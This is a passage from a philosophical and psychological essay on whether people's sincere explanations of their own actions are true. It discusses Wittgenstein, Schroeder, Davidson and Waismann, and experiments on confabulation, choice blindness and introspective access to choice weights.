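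If de la Puente were right that people never hit on a motive they cannot state, *g* would be zero and the total would fall only from 74 to 72 per cent. Mixed motives make more difference. Suppose that in 90 of the 180 sincere but false cases the speaker named a second motive that was also real. Counting those explanations as incomplete but true raises the total from 74 to 83 per cent.

A listener with a perfect lie detector could discard the 80 lies in the table, and 740 of the remaining 920 explanations, or about 80 per cent, would be true. The detector could not pick out the 180 that are still false, because they are as sincere as the true ones. She would gain more if speakers were more willing to admit ignorance. If half of those who could not state their motive said "I don't know", and the other half were still right one time in ten, 730 of the 820 sincere explanations left would be true,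 or 89 per cent.

The listener can also consider the kind of action being explained, since there is no reason to expect motives that cannot be put into words to be equally common in every kind. Suppose they cause 60 per cent of repeated and puzzling lapses, such as forgetting the same person again and again. With the same accuracy as before, only 42 per cent of people's explanations of those lapses would be true.

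## Can a person be mistaken about her own reasons?

De la Puente thinks that someone with an unconscious motive cannot sincerely give a true explanation of what she did, and he traces this thesis back to Wittgenstein. But Wittgenstein also seems to think that her sincere explanation cannot be false. Schroeder (2017), in *Reasons and First-Person Authority*, quotes a passage in which Wittgenstein remarks that people do not generally know the causes of what they do and often name the wrong ones, but that a person's reason is different: "Strangely enough, he cannot be mistaken in specifying his reason."

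### Reasons and causes

In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein imagines showing someone a colour sample, telling him "this colour I call 'red'", and then ordering him to paint a red patch. If asked why he used that colour, the painter might give a reason by pointing to the sample and saying that his patch matches it. Or he might give a cause by saying that he heard the word "red" while looking at the sample, so the colour now comes to mind whenever he hears the word. The causal explanation is a hypothesis that further experience could support or undermine, but the reason needs no support from experience.

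The painter may have copied the sample, but Wittgenstein allows that he may have painted automatically and thought of the sample only when someone asked him about the patch. He would still be giving a reason, but as a "justification post hoc", which need not be anything that moved him to paint as he did.

Wittgenstein (1979), in *Lectures on Philosophy*, discusses a man who says he entered a room because there was a lecture there. Wittgenstein suggests that the man's reason may be nothing more than the reason he gives when asked. He adds that it makes no sense to speak of finding a reason by experiment.

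Queloz (2017), in *Two Orders of Things*, shows that even if people were certain of their reasons and had to guess at causes, this would not prove that reasons are not causes. A woman may be certain who her father is and have no idea who a masked man is, but the masked man may still be her father. In the same way, her reason might be a cause even if she is sure of one and unsure of the other. People also know some causes immediately. Someone who jumps at a sudden light can say at once what startled him, though Schroeder points out that he could be wrong, since an electrode in his brain might have made him jump at that moment.

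Queloz takes Wittgenstein's point to be about how people use the word "reason". They treat a speaker's sincere statement as settling what her reason was, much as they let a player in a game decide which card she plays. Her authority does not come from observing something hidden, which a brain scanner might one day detect more accurately. Wittgenstein imagines a man who always guesses correctly what someone else is thinking. Ordinarily, only the other person's truthful confirmation would show that he had guessed correctly.

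This is more convincing about passing thoughts than about what led someone to act, because listeners often have other evidence of why a person acted. If a man says he goes to a café for the coffee but stops going as soon as a certain waiter leaves, his friends have some reason to doubt him. Queloz accepts that insincerity and self-deception can defeat a speaker's authority, but regards them as exceptions that make sense only where people usually take one another's word. If so, Wittgenstein can allow that some sincere explanations are false, but not that they normally are.

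### Freud's muddle

Wittgenstein used the contrast between reasons and causes against Freud, who thought that a joke can both express and conceal a wish, such as a wish to slander someone. Freud claimed that analysis could tell a patient why he laughed when he did not know, and the analyst was supposed to have succeeded if the patient agreed. Wittgenstein saw "a muddle here between a cause and a reason". If the analyst is looking for a cause, the patient's agreement does not matter, just as it does not matter whether he agrees with a doctor about the cause of his stomach-ache. If the analyst is looking for a reason, the patient's agreement is essential, but then the analyst has not made the kind of scientific discovery Freud claimed.

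Ben-Moshe's *On Wittgenstein's Notion of a Surveyable Representation* discusses a patient who obsessively fears that his father will die. For Freud, a hidden fantasy of killing the father might cause this fear. On the reading Ben-Moshe finds in Wittgenstein, the fantasy is instead a pattern that runs through the patient's life and shows in his behaviour. The analyst places the symptoms side by side until the patient sees the pattern, as a critic might help a listener hear the climax of a piece of music.

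Wittgenstein admits that a person who comes to agree with an analyst about her reason was not conscious of it at the time. This creates a difficulty for his claim that people cannot be mistaken about their reasons. Suppose a man sincerely says that he laughed at the wordplay, and a year later, after analysis, sincerely says that he laughed because he disliked the person the joke was about. If his second answer corrects the first, he was mistaken about his reason. If each answer is right because he gave it sincerely, his reason for laughing changed a year after he laughed.

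*Wittgenstein on Freud's 'abominable mess' (1990)* distinguishes two things that Wittgenstein meant by "reason". Sometimes he meant what a person says when asked why she did something, and sometimes what an experience turns out to have meant to her when she reflects on it. The man's second answer might then be a fuller description of his laughter rather than a correction of his first answer. The first answer would still be true, but only if he really did laugh at the wordplay.

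The patient's agreement is also a weak test of an interpretation. Freud insisted that it be sincere, and warned that a simple "yes" could be a form of resistance. The philosopher Donald Levy accused Wittgenstein of contradicting himself by letting the patient decide whether an interpretation is correct while complaining that Freud imposed a mythology on patients. Franciotti (2017), in *Wittgenstein on Freud's Psychoanalysis*, replies that the two positions are compatible, because the analyst first teaches the patient to think in psychoanalytic terms, and the patient then agrees in those terms. This answers Levy's charge, but not Grünbaum's objection that the patient's agreement may come from the analyst's suggestion.

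### Fanny Robin's snowball

Schroeder defends first-person authority without relying on psychoanalysis, by comparing reasons with pains and passing preferences. If someone can sincerely say that something hurts, or that she would like a cup of tea, she is right. Likewise, Schroeder holds, a person's reason for what she is doing is whatever she can honestly say when someone asks "Why are you doing it?"

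His main argument is about what it means to act intentionally. A woman puts a card into a slot and presses some buttons to pay for a bicycle, which she wants for weekend rides. If she could not say what she was pressing the buttons for, or that she was pressing them just for the sake of it, she would not be paying for anything intentionally and might only be fidgeting. So knowing her reason is part of knowing what she is doing.

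Schroeder also uses an example from Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*. Fanny Robin throws a snowball and hits a wall, which puzzles an onlooker. Then she throws another at a first-floor window, and the onlooker realises that she was aiming at the window all along. The second throw explains the first because she is still trying to do the same thing. Now suppose that after the first throw she says, "I want to hit that window to attract Sergeant Troy's attention." Her words explain the throw in the same way as the second snowball does. She doesn't have to look back at what happened in her mind before she threw, and her ability to say what she wants is no more surprising than her ability to throw again.

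Once Troy has come to the window, she no longer wants to hit it. She can still explain herself by saying what she would want if she had not yet succeeded, but her answer becomes less secure the longer she waits. Schroeder grants a person full authority only over what she says about her reasons in the present tense. He extends that authority to the recent past on the assumption that she has not changed her mind, and accepts that people make mistakes about what they did months or years ago. In one of his examples, a man first thinks of buying a bicycle because he feels sorry for a struggling shopkeeper. By the time he buys it, he is looking forward to weekend rides and no longer cares much about the shop. If he says that he bought it for the rides, he is right about his reason, even though pity first gave him the idea.

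These limits remove part of the conflict with de la Puente. Max, who keeps forgetting to collect his mother from the airport, does not forget her intentionally, at least not in the way Fanny Robin throws a snowball. When he blames his hectic work, he is therefore guessing at the cause of a lapse, not stating the reason for which he acted. Even on Schroeder's account, he can be as wrong about that cause as anyone else.

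Intentional actions with a hidden motive are a harder case for Schroeder's view. He imagines telling someone off for being impolite, when a careful observer can see that he would have been much less angry if he were not also jealous of the person. Schroeder thinks that impoliteness was still his reason, and that jealousy explains why he overdid it. This seems right if the rudeness would have annoyed him anyway. But if he would have let the same remark pass from anyone else, it is less clear why his sincere answer should settle what his reason was.

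Keeling (2018), in *Knowing Our Reasons*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Wittgenstein. She believes that people know their reasons in a way that others cannot, by looking at the world instead of into themselves. Someone who wonders why she expects sunshine considers the reasons to expect it, such as a clear sky, and can then give that as her reason. Keeling even argues that anyone who has such a reason must be in a position to know it. But people may find a good reason this way even when a different one moved them. Gascón's voter, who chose a candidate from her own city and cited the candidate's honesty, could have used the same method and believed that honesty was her reason.

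### Two reasons and one action

In 1963, Davidson gave the argument that turned most philosophers against Wittgenstein's view. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains, people often have many reasons for doing what they do but act on only one of them. Suppose the woman who vacuumed early wanted to annoy her neighbour and also knew she would have no time later. Davidson argued that the reason she acted on is the one that caused her to act. If he is right, a sincere speaker can be mistaken about her reason, because she can be mistaken about causes.

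Davidson's opponents reply that a reason can cause an action without being the reason for which the person acted. Brewer discusses one of Davidson's own examples, in which an exhausted climber wants to be rid of the weight of her partner on the rope. She realises that she could do this by letting go, and the thought unnerves her so much that her grip loosens and he falls. Her wish and her belief caused her to drop him, but she did not drop him for that reason, because she did not drop him intentionally.

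Roderick Chisholm described a man on his way to commit a murder whose plan agitates him so much that he drives carelessly and runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be his intended victim. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains, and requiring that an intention cause the action does not exclude them.

The problem also arises with intentional actions. In another version of Schroeder's bicycle story, a man hears a moving account of the shop's difficulties and goes there to buy a bicycle. He already planned to buy one for his own use, and the story only reminded him. The thought of helping the shop caused his action, but it was not his reason. Some philosophers answer that a reason must cause an action "in the right way". Davidson admitted that he could not say what the right way was, and Schroeder suspects that people first decide on other grounds what the reason was, and only then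 call its causal path the right one.

These examples show that causing an action is not enough to make something a person's reason. They do not show that something could be her reason if it made no difference to what she did, and this is the part of Davidson's challenge that matters here. If the woman would never have vacuumed early except to annoy her neighbour, most people would say that lack of time was an excuse, even if she had come to believe it. Schroeder disagrees, and accepts that a person can rightly give something as her reason when it played "perhaps no role at all" among the causes of what she did. His account protects her answer from error, but it also makes the answer much less useful to someone who wants to know what moved her.

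There may be a middle position. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* points out that Davidson needs the further idea that one reason moved the person more strongly than another, and that philosophers who reject causal accounts can use this idea too. Queloz also thinks the two sides are closer than they appear. Wittgenstein denied that reasons are causes inside a person, but he left open whether explaining an action by a reason might be a special kind of causal explanation. Davidson later denied that beliefs and intentions were "little entities lodged in the brain".

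### Raskolnikov's five answers

Waismann, who worked closely with Wittgenstein for some years, came to think that people are often unsure of their motives and that repression has little to do with it. Heuer's *Motives and Interpretations* reconstructs this view from Waismann's essay *Will and Motive*. His central example is the scene in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment* in which Raskolnikov confesses to Sonya that he has murdered a pawnbroker and her half-sister, and the two try to work out why.

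In *Crime and Punishment*, Raskolnikov tries to tell Sonya honestly why he committed murder, but each answer soon seems wrong to him. Sonya suggests that he was hungry or wanted to help his mother, but he thinks there was something more evil in it. He says he wanted to be a Napoleon, a man to whom ordinary rules do not apply, and then dismisses this as empty words. He says he did it for the money, and Sonya replies that this cannot be right. He then says he wanted to take a risk, purely for himself, and finally that the devil led him astray.

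This scene is a problem for the view that a person's reason is whatever she sincerely says it is. Raskolnikov gives several reasons in one conversation, and he drops them because he thinks they are wrong, not because he has changed his mind about what to do. Schroeder could say that Raskolnikov is unclear about his reasons, and that in such cases there may be no single reason to find. But if that is right, Raskolnikov's sincere statement that he did it for the money did not make it true.

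Suppose a woman kills a man out of hatred. Waismann prefers to count her actions as part of the hatred, and he does not conclude that some inner cause would settle the question. If her hatred were an inner state that caused the killing, it should be possible to describe it apart from everything it made her do. But without the insults, the avoidance, the fantasies of harming him and the bodily agitation, perhaps all that remains is the calm thought that he is hateful, which would hardly explain a murder. Heuer notes that someone who defends the causal view could count the bodily agitation, but not the killing, as part of the hatred.

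Waismann holds that "a motive is a kind of meaning", and that to state a motive is to interpret an action so that it makes sense. When he asks why he wrote his essay, he lists eight motives, including interest in the question, a wish to measure himself against philosophers who had avoided it, and a worry about his own weak will. Yet he remembers no decision to write the essay and was not aware of any of these motives when he began. He says he can still claim them because he knows himself fairly well, and so knows from experience which motives he can ascribe to himself. Sonya uses the same kind of knowledge about Raskolnikov when she tells him that he is not a man to kill for money.

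Heuer asks where this self-knowledge comes from. If people learn what they are like by learning why they did things, they cannot always use that knowledge to work out why they did them. She also asks whether there is a true answer for Raskolnikov to find, and thinks Waismann wavers on this. If there is no true answer, Raskolnikov's answers can be more or less illuminating, but de la Puente could not call any of them necessarily false.

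Heuer argues that people can be unsure which considerations they acted on, as well as whether a drive such as hatred moved them. Raskolnikov had thought about the money before the murder, so he knew that it was a reason for killing the pawnbroker, but he doubts whether it was his reason. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon would say that it was, since he thinks that people cannot choose which of the considerations they recognise will move them. If that is right, people who leave out a consideration they recognised are usually giving an incomplete explanation, not a false one.

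### Professor Moody's grades

The most promising way to reconcile Wittgenstein with the psychologists is to treat them as answering different questions. Sandis thinks that people usually give a correct report of their agential reasons, the considerations they acted on. He describes these reasons as "nested" in further facts about a person's mood, upbringing, past or brain, which explain why those considerations moved her.

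Professor Moody, for example, can be in a bad mood and still truthfully tell a student that he gave her essay a low mark because he thought its structure was weak and its reference to the singer Julio Iglesias pedestrian. But if she asks whether he grades purely on merit, he will wrongly say yes. Sandis calls him self-deceived about his grading in general, but denies that his moods were his "real reasons" for any particular grade.

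Prejudice can work in the same way. Frank gives a job to Arno instead of Maureen because he believes that Arno types faster. Maureen is at least as fast, but Frank believes otherwise because of a bias against women that he does not know he has. He can correctly say that he hired Arno for his typing. Sandis thinks the distinction between the consideration Frank acted on and the bias behind it matters in law, because whether an act counts as a hate crime, for example, may depend on the considerations for which someone did it. But if Maureen asked why she did not get the job, she would learn very little from Frank's honest answer.

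Sandis thinks that agential reasons are things a person believes about the world, such as that Arno types faster, and that it is up to her to weigh them and decide. He does not think that she finds them by introspection, so he denies that a mistake about them could be a failure to introspect properly. He still thinks that people can be mistaken, and he proposes a test. If packaging would make a shopper buy a detergent whatever she believed about its quality, then her stated reason, that it cleans better, played no part in her choice. If the packaging influenced her only by making her believe that the detergent was better, her stated reason was a real one.

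Sandis is confident that everyday explanations usually pass, and he reinterprets Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment accordingly. He also cites a market-research study in which housewives tried three detergents, identical except for their boxes. They complained that the detergent in the yellow box was too strong and that the one in the mostly blue box left clothes dirty, but they praised the third. Sandis infers that the boxes worked by changing what the women believed about the detergents. That is plausible, but the women's comments alone do not prove it, because the box might have made a woman like a detergent and, separately, made her praise how it cleaned.

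The same doubt applies to Moody. Perhaps his mood made him see a weak structure, which led him to lower the grade, or perhaps his mood lowered the grade directly and also sent him looking for faults. In both cases he would sincerely say that he lowered the grade because of the structure, but this would be true only in the first. A colleague could find out more by giving him a better organised version of the essay on an equally bad day. If he gave it the same grade, the structure probably wasn't his reason for lowering the first one.

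Sandis concedes that some explanations fail his test. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about taboo violations that harmed nobody, such as a case of incest. They gave one reason after another for condemning the act, dropped each when the interviewer showed that it did not apply, and seldom changed their verdict. Sandis concludes that disgust caused their belief that the act was wrong, and that they held this belief for no reason. He accepts that people in such cases confabulate, meaning that they sincerely give an explanation that has no basis.

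In another case, described by Wittgenstein, a man puts up his umbrella because a hypnotist has told him to, then sincerely says that he wanted to check whether it was in good condition. Sandis thinks the man had no agential reason and has invented one. Schroeder is willing to call the man's answer his reason, because it is the best justification the man can think of. They differ over the word "reason", but agree that the answer does not explain why he put up the umbrella.

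Sandis's distinction therefore answers de la Puente's thesis where a hidden motive works through the consideration that a person reports, as it may with Moody and Frank. It does not help where the motive bypasses that consideration. If Freud's young patient would have gone through her bedtime ritual even in a room with nothing in it that could make a noise, then quiet was not her reason, however sincerely she gave it. Sandis also mentions a second version of Frank, who honestly believes that Arno and Maureen are equally good in every respect and thinks he is picking one at random. This Frank has no belief about typing for his bias to work through. When he tells Maureen that it could just as easily have been her, he is sincere but wrong, though showing this might take records of many such choices.

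## How accurate are people when experimenters know what influenced them?

Psychologists can check a sincere explanation more easily than an everyday listener can, because they can introduce the influence themselves. They randomly divide people into groups and change one thing for one group. If the groups then behave differently, the change had an effect, and the psychologists can ask people whether they noticed the effect.

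### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In their best-known study, they posed as market researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and when asked whether it could have affected their choice, almost everyone said no.

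Nisbett and Wilson came across this effect by accident, after failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the clothes. They were not sure what caused it. As Sandis notes, they suggested in a 1978 paper that people favoured whatever they had looked at last, which would support Newell and Shanks's doubt that position itself was the cause. People also do not always favour the item on the right. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists many later experiments in which people favoured the middle of a row, with items ranging from chewing gum to photographs of faces.

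Uhlmann's *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition* summarises Newell and Shanks's view that researchers find more awareness when they measure it better. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that many studies use measures that lack reliability, relevance, immediacy or sensitivity. Roughly, a measure is reliable if people answer the same way whether or not the truth is embarrassing, relevant if it concerns what really influenced the person, immediate if the question is asked promptly, and sensitive if it helps her remember. In the stocking study, the interviewers asked promptly, but they may have asked about the wrong influence, and Nisbett and Wilson admit that shoppers could have denied it to avoid looking silly.

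But better measures do not always reveal awareness. In a version of the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people win and lose money by drawing cards from several decks, players learned to make good choices before they could say what they had learned. The measure of awareness met all four standards, but the study had too little statistical power to settle the matter.

Several of Nisbett and Wilson's other studies are harder to dismiss. In one, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and were later asked to name a detergent. The researchers expected the pair to make more of them say "Tide". Across eight cues, the share of students who gave the expected word doubled, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers, and said things like "My mother uses Tide". Some of these explanations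 may have been correct, since about half of the students who gave an expected word would presumably have done so without the cue. When the researchers asked about the cues directly, about a third of students said that the words had probably affected them. But nobody reported an influence for some of the expected words, and for others the number of people who reported one was more than twice the researchers' estimate of how many had been influenced.

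People also got the direction of an influence wrong. Students watched one of two interviews with the same teacher, who had a European accent and behaved warmly in one and coldly in the other. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, although these were essentially the same in both. They said these traits had made them like him less, when disliking him had made them find the traits irritating.

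Others reported influences that did not exist. One group read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown, and another read the same scene without a passage about the baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving people found the scene, yet 86 per cent of those who read it said it had added to the impact. People did better when they watched an out-of-focus film. The poor focus had no detectable effect on their ratings, and most of them correctly said so, although 27 per cent thought it had lowered at least one rating.

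A lack of words does not explain these mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson used mostly verbal influences so that anyone aware of an influence could describe it. They also chose trivial subjects, so that people would have little reason to protect their self-esteem. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, argued that people cannot observe much of their own mental life because of how the mind is built, whether or not they want to avoid knowing about it. They distinguish this from repression, for which they found suggestive evidence but no study that met all their criteria. If Max, who forgets to collect his mother, has repressed his anger, he may become aware of it once whatever is blocking it has gone. But if the process that made him forget is inaccessible in Wilson and Dunn's sense, introspection will not reveal it, and he will have to learn about it from his behaviour.

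We can learn little from these studies about how often people are wrong in general, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be mistaken. They also admit that they were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect. Most of the things they expected to matter made no difference.

### Would a stranger give the same answer?

If people do not observe what influenced them, they must base their explanations on something else. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that they use shared theories about what usually causes what. A woman who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there may have asked herself why people enjoy parties, and then checked only that her worst enemies had not come. She may be right, like Gascón's buyer of bottled water, without knowing anything that a stranger could not have guessed.

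Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea by asking women to read a long file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five factors, including whether the file described her as attractive, mentioned excellent academic results, or said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each factor had affected their ratings. Other people, who had not read the file, guessed how such factors would affect their own judgement.

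The table shows how closely the participants' average reports matched the true effects and the strangers' guesses. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judgement of the applicant | Participants' reports and true effects | Participants' reports and strangers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she was | 0.94 | 0.99 |
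| How likeable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants reported very accurately what influenced their judgements of intelligence, presumably because everyone knows that good academic results suggest it, but their reports about the other three judgements were almost useless. The strangers were about as accurate as the participants on each judgement. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an informed outsider's guess.

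Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that several of these studies used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed Nisbett and Bellows's data and found clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes. Averages can hide such access. If a third of participants know how the spilled coffee affected them and the rest repeat what everyone would assume, the average report will look much like the common assumption. Each correlation in the table also compares only five averages, so one unusual result could change it substantially.

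*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) raises a different problem. It describes tests that rely on agreement between participants and strangers as confounded, because that agreement is ambiguous. One reason to accept this is that the strangers might have imagined themselves reading the file and drawn on genuine knowledge of their own reactions. The two groups could then give the same answers without having reached them in the same way.

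Nisbett and Wilson's claim is also narrower than it is often taken to be. They accept that a person often knows what she was paying attention to and whether she was pursuing a particular intention, and that this can make her explanations better than an observer's. On their view, Fanny Robin could know that she threw a snowball to attract Sergeant Troy's attention. According to *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), critics of introspection have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes. A shopper may be aware of comparing the stockings without being aware of what made the last pair seem best. This distinction defends introspection, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the shopper preferred that pair.

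### A hundred choices each

Nisbett and Bellows's participants each judged only one applicant, so nobody could tell how the coffee had affected any particular participant. To find out what matters to an individual, a researcher needs to see that person make many choices. Earlier psychologists had done this with stockbrokers and clinical psychologists, who also said how much weight they gave to various facts about a share or a patient. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that these reports usually matched the experts' judgements to some extent, but thought the experts might only be reciting what they had learned in training. They suggested checking whether an expert's report predicted her own judgements any better than her beliefs about how a colleague would judge did.

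Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran a more thorough version of this test on members of the American public. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. A table described both options by nine features, such as the size of a home or the quality of its kitchen, and participants had to wait seven seconds before choosing. The researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose, but not that they would have to report on it.

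Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each feature, on a scale from not at all to completely. They also said whether they had used certain shortcuts, such as basing their decision on a single feature or treating all the features they cared about as equally important.

The researchers then worked out the weights from the choices themselves. In the simplest model, the value of an option is

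*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉,

where each *x* is the option's score on a feature and each *w* is the weight that the person gives to that feature. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that only size and kitchen quality matter. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and Home B scores 0.3 and 0.6. Someone who gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20 values A at 0.415 and B at 0.345, so she should tend to choose A. Someone who weights both at 0.5 values A at 0.35 and B at 0.45, and should tend to choose B. One choice reveals little, but over 100 choices a computer can find the weights that best fit what the person did. The researchers also fitted models of the shortcuts, since only 40 per cent of participants seemed to weigh everything up in the full way that earlier studies had assumed.

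Finally, the researchers compared each person's reported and fitted weights. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single feature, so they only had to name it to get a perfect score. Excluding everyone who relied on a single feature, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. Participants were less accurate about their shortcuts. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified the right combination, while about 17 per cent would have done so by chance.

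Morris and colleagues tested whether outsiders could do as well by showing them all of one participant's choices and paying them according to how accurately they worked out her weights. The observers' average correlation was 0.17 lower than the participants' for homes and 0.25 lower for films, or about 0.63 and 0.32. Participants therefore passed Nisbett and Wilson's test. The participants' accuracy also surprised specialists. When the researchers described the first studies to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44, and none predicted one above 0.80.

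The participants' advantage may not come from introspection. Someone might know from experience that she hates small homes, and infer that size mattered to her. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the participant in traits such as age and race. But they do not claim to have ruled it out. They suggest testing it by influencing people's choices with subtle visual cues, whose effects would be hard to guess, and seeing whether people can report the change.

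Until someone does this, the results are compatible with much of what Nisbett and Wilson found. Morris and colleagues asked about features that the table displayed and that anyone might care about when renting a home. The stocking study concerned an influence that hardly anyone would consider a reason to prefer one pair to another. People may know fairly well which features of an option they care about, but know much less about how order or context affects their view of those features. In Sandis's terms, they would know their agential reasons better than the facts in which those reasons are nested.

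Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who described themselves as more insightful were not reliably more accurate. Other researchers have begun to use similar tests. The test in Cash (2023) needs only 14 choices, each between three options with six features, and *Worth the Weight* compares 436 people with several language models.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

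Participants in those studies knew what they had chosen. In a 2005 experiment on what they called choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues misled participants about their choices. They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) placed this research in the context of Nisbett and Wilson's article, which psychologists cited constantly although no research programme was building on it.

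In this design, unlike the one with the stockings, the experimenter does not need to know what caused the original choice. If a man says he chose a woman for her earrings, but the woman he actually chose wore none, the earrings cannot have been his reason. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin found that people failed to notice the switch in 79.6 per cent of cases.

But not all their explanations were false. *Refining our understanding of choice* (2015) points out that a sizeable minority of people notice the swap, and that some of those who don't still give reasons that are true of their original choice. Others may have changed their minds without realising it. Someone who comes to prefer the second face when she looks at it may give her real reasons for preferring it, and be wrong only in thinking that she preferred it all along.

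The effect also occurs with moral opinions. *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* (Keeling, 2018) describes an experiment by Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg in which people rated their agreement with moral statements. The experimenters secretly reversed two of the statements and read them back, and 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Two people had agreed that an action may be permissible even if it might harm the innocent, but then explained why nobody should ever harm innocent people.

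Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices an expert interviewer helped the participant describe how she had made the choice. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013) reports that participants who had this help noticed the switch 80 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but can become aware of it with the right kind of attention. The result is strong evidence that people don't inevitably miss such switches, but weaker evidence that the participants learned why they had chosen. Describing a choice in detail is likely to help a participant remember which face she chose, so she could recognise the wrong photograph without knowing what had attracted her to the right one.

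Memory may explain much of the error in these experiments. *'I would not have done that'* (Sawa, Cremer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 500 people in total, in which people selectively forgot their unsuccessful guesses within minutes and did not realise it. When they tried to recall a decision, they combined what they remembered with what they thought they would have decided and what they would decide now. This complicates Schroeder's view that a speaker's authority extends to the recent past as long as she has not changed her mind, because she may not be able to tell whether she has changed it.

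Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. The most striking false explanations come from people who have had this operation. In most people, the left half of the brain controls speech. The left half also controls the right hand and receives what the person sees to the right of the point she is looking at. The right half controls the left hand and receives what she sees to the left of that point. After the operation, an experimenter can show something to one half without the other half receiving it.

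In 1978, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described a patient known as P.S. They showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, and asked him to point to pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left to a shovel. When they asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He did not say he was guessing, although the speaking half of his brain had received no information about the snow.

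This is perhaps the closest experimental match to de la Puente's thesis. The snow led P.S. to choose the shovel, but he could not say so when asked, and the explanation he sincerely gave was false. However, this was because surgery had stopped the two halves of his brain from exchanging the information, as they can in an intact brain. The case shows how easily a person can produce a plausible explanation without the relevant facts and without feeling that anything is missing, but not how often this happens to other people.

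### Why people do not say "I don't know"

P.S. could have said that he didn't know why he had pointed to the shovel. People do sometimes admit this kind of ignorance. Nisbett and Wilson observe that people who are asked how they recalled their mother's maiden name usually say that it just came to them. But people who are asked why they like something nearly always have an answer. A theory of confabulation has to explain why people admit ignorance in the first case but rarely in the second.

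Nisbett and Wilson argue that people have theories about why anyone would like a pair of stockings, but none about how names come to mind. People do not think they are guessing, because a plausible answer occurs to them quickly and feels like something they have observed. Using brain scans, Vogel found that when people make up reasons for choices they never made, they use a network of brain areas also involved in understanding other people. This offers some support for the idea that people interpret themselves much as they interpret others, but it does not show that they do so when their explanations are correct.

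Keeling thinks this account is incomplete. If people explained themselves just as they explain others, they should make the same kinds of mistake in both cases, but they seem to favour agential reasons when they talk about themselves. In a study by Bertram Malle and colleagues, people described a recent conflict with a partner, friend or parent and explained what each side had done. An observer who had read a person's account gave fewer agential reasons for that person's behaviour than the person had, and more often mentioned other causes, such as character. Emily Pronin and colleagues gave pairs of people a supposed test of social intelligence, then told one of each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. Those with good scores thought better of the test. People were readier to believe that the score had biased the other person's opinion of the test than their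 own.

When Pronin and Matthew Kugler let participants read what the other person had been thinking while judging the test, this hardly changed how biased they thought that person was. That counts against the explanation that people judge themselves differently simply because they have more evidence about themselves, some of it misleading.

Another theory is that people confabulate to avoid the embarrassment of having no answer. Keeling objects that people also confabulate in private. Wilson and colleagues asked participants to write down their reasons for an attitude and assured them that nobody would read them, and the participants still confabulated. This is a good objection to the simplest form of the theory, but perhaps not to every form, because someone who has had to justify herself to parents and teachers since childhood may keep doing so out of habit when she is alone.

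Keeling's own view is that people want to have met a rational obligation to be able to say what they base their beliefs and preferences on. If I believe that it will rain tomorrow, I ought to be able to give my reason for that belief, such as the forecast. Saying that I tend to trust people in authority would not be enough, even if that is true and helps to explain my belief. Someone whose preference is not based on any reason has nothing suitable to say, but she still wants to have met the obligation. So she settles on something that would have been a good reason, such as the sheerness of the stockings, and believes that it was her reason.

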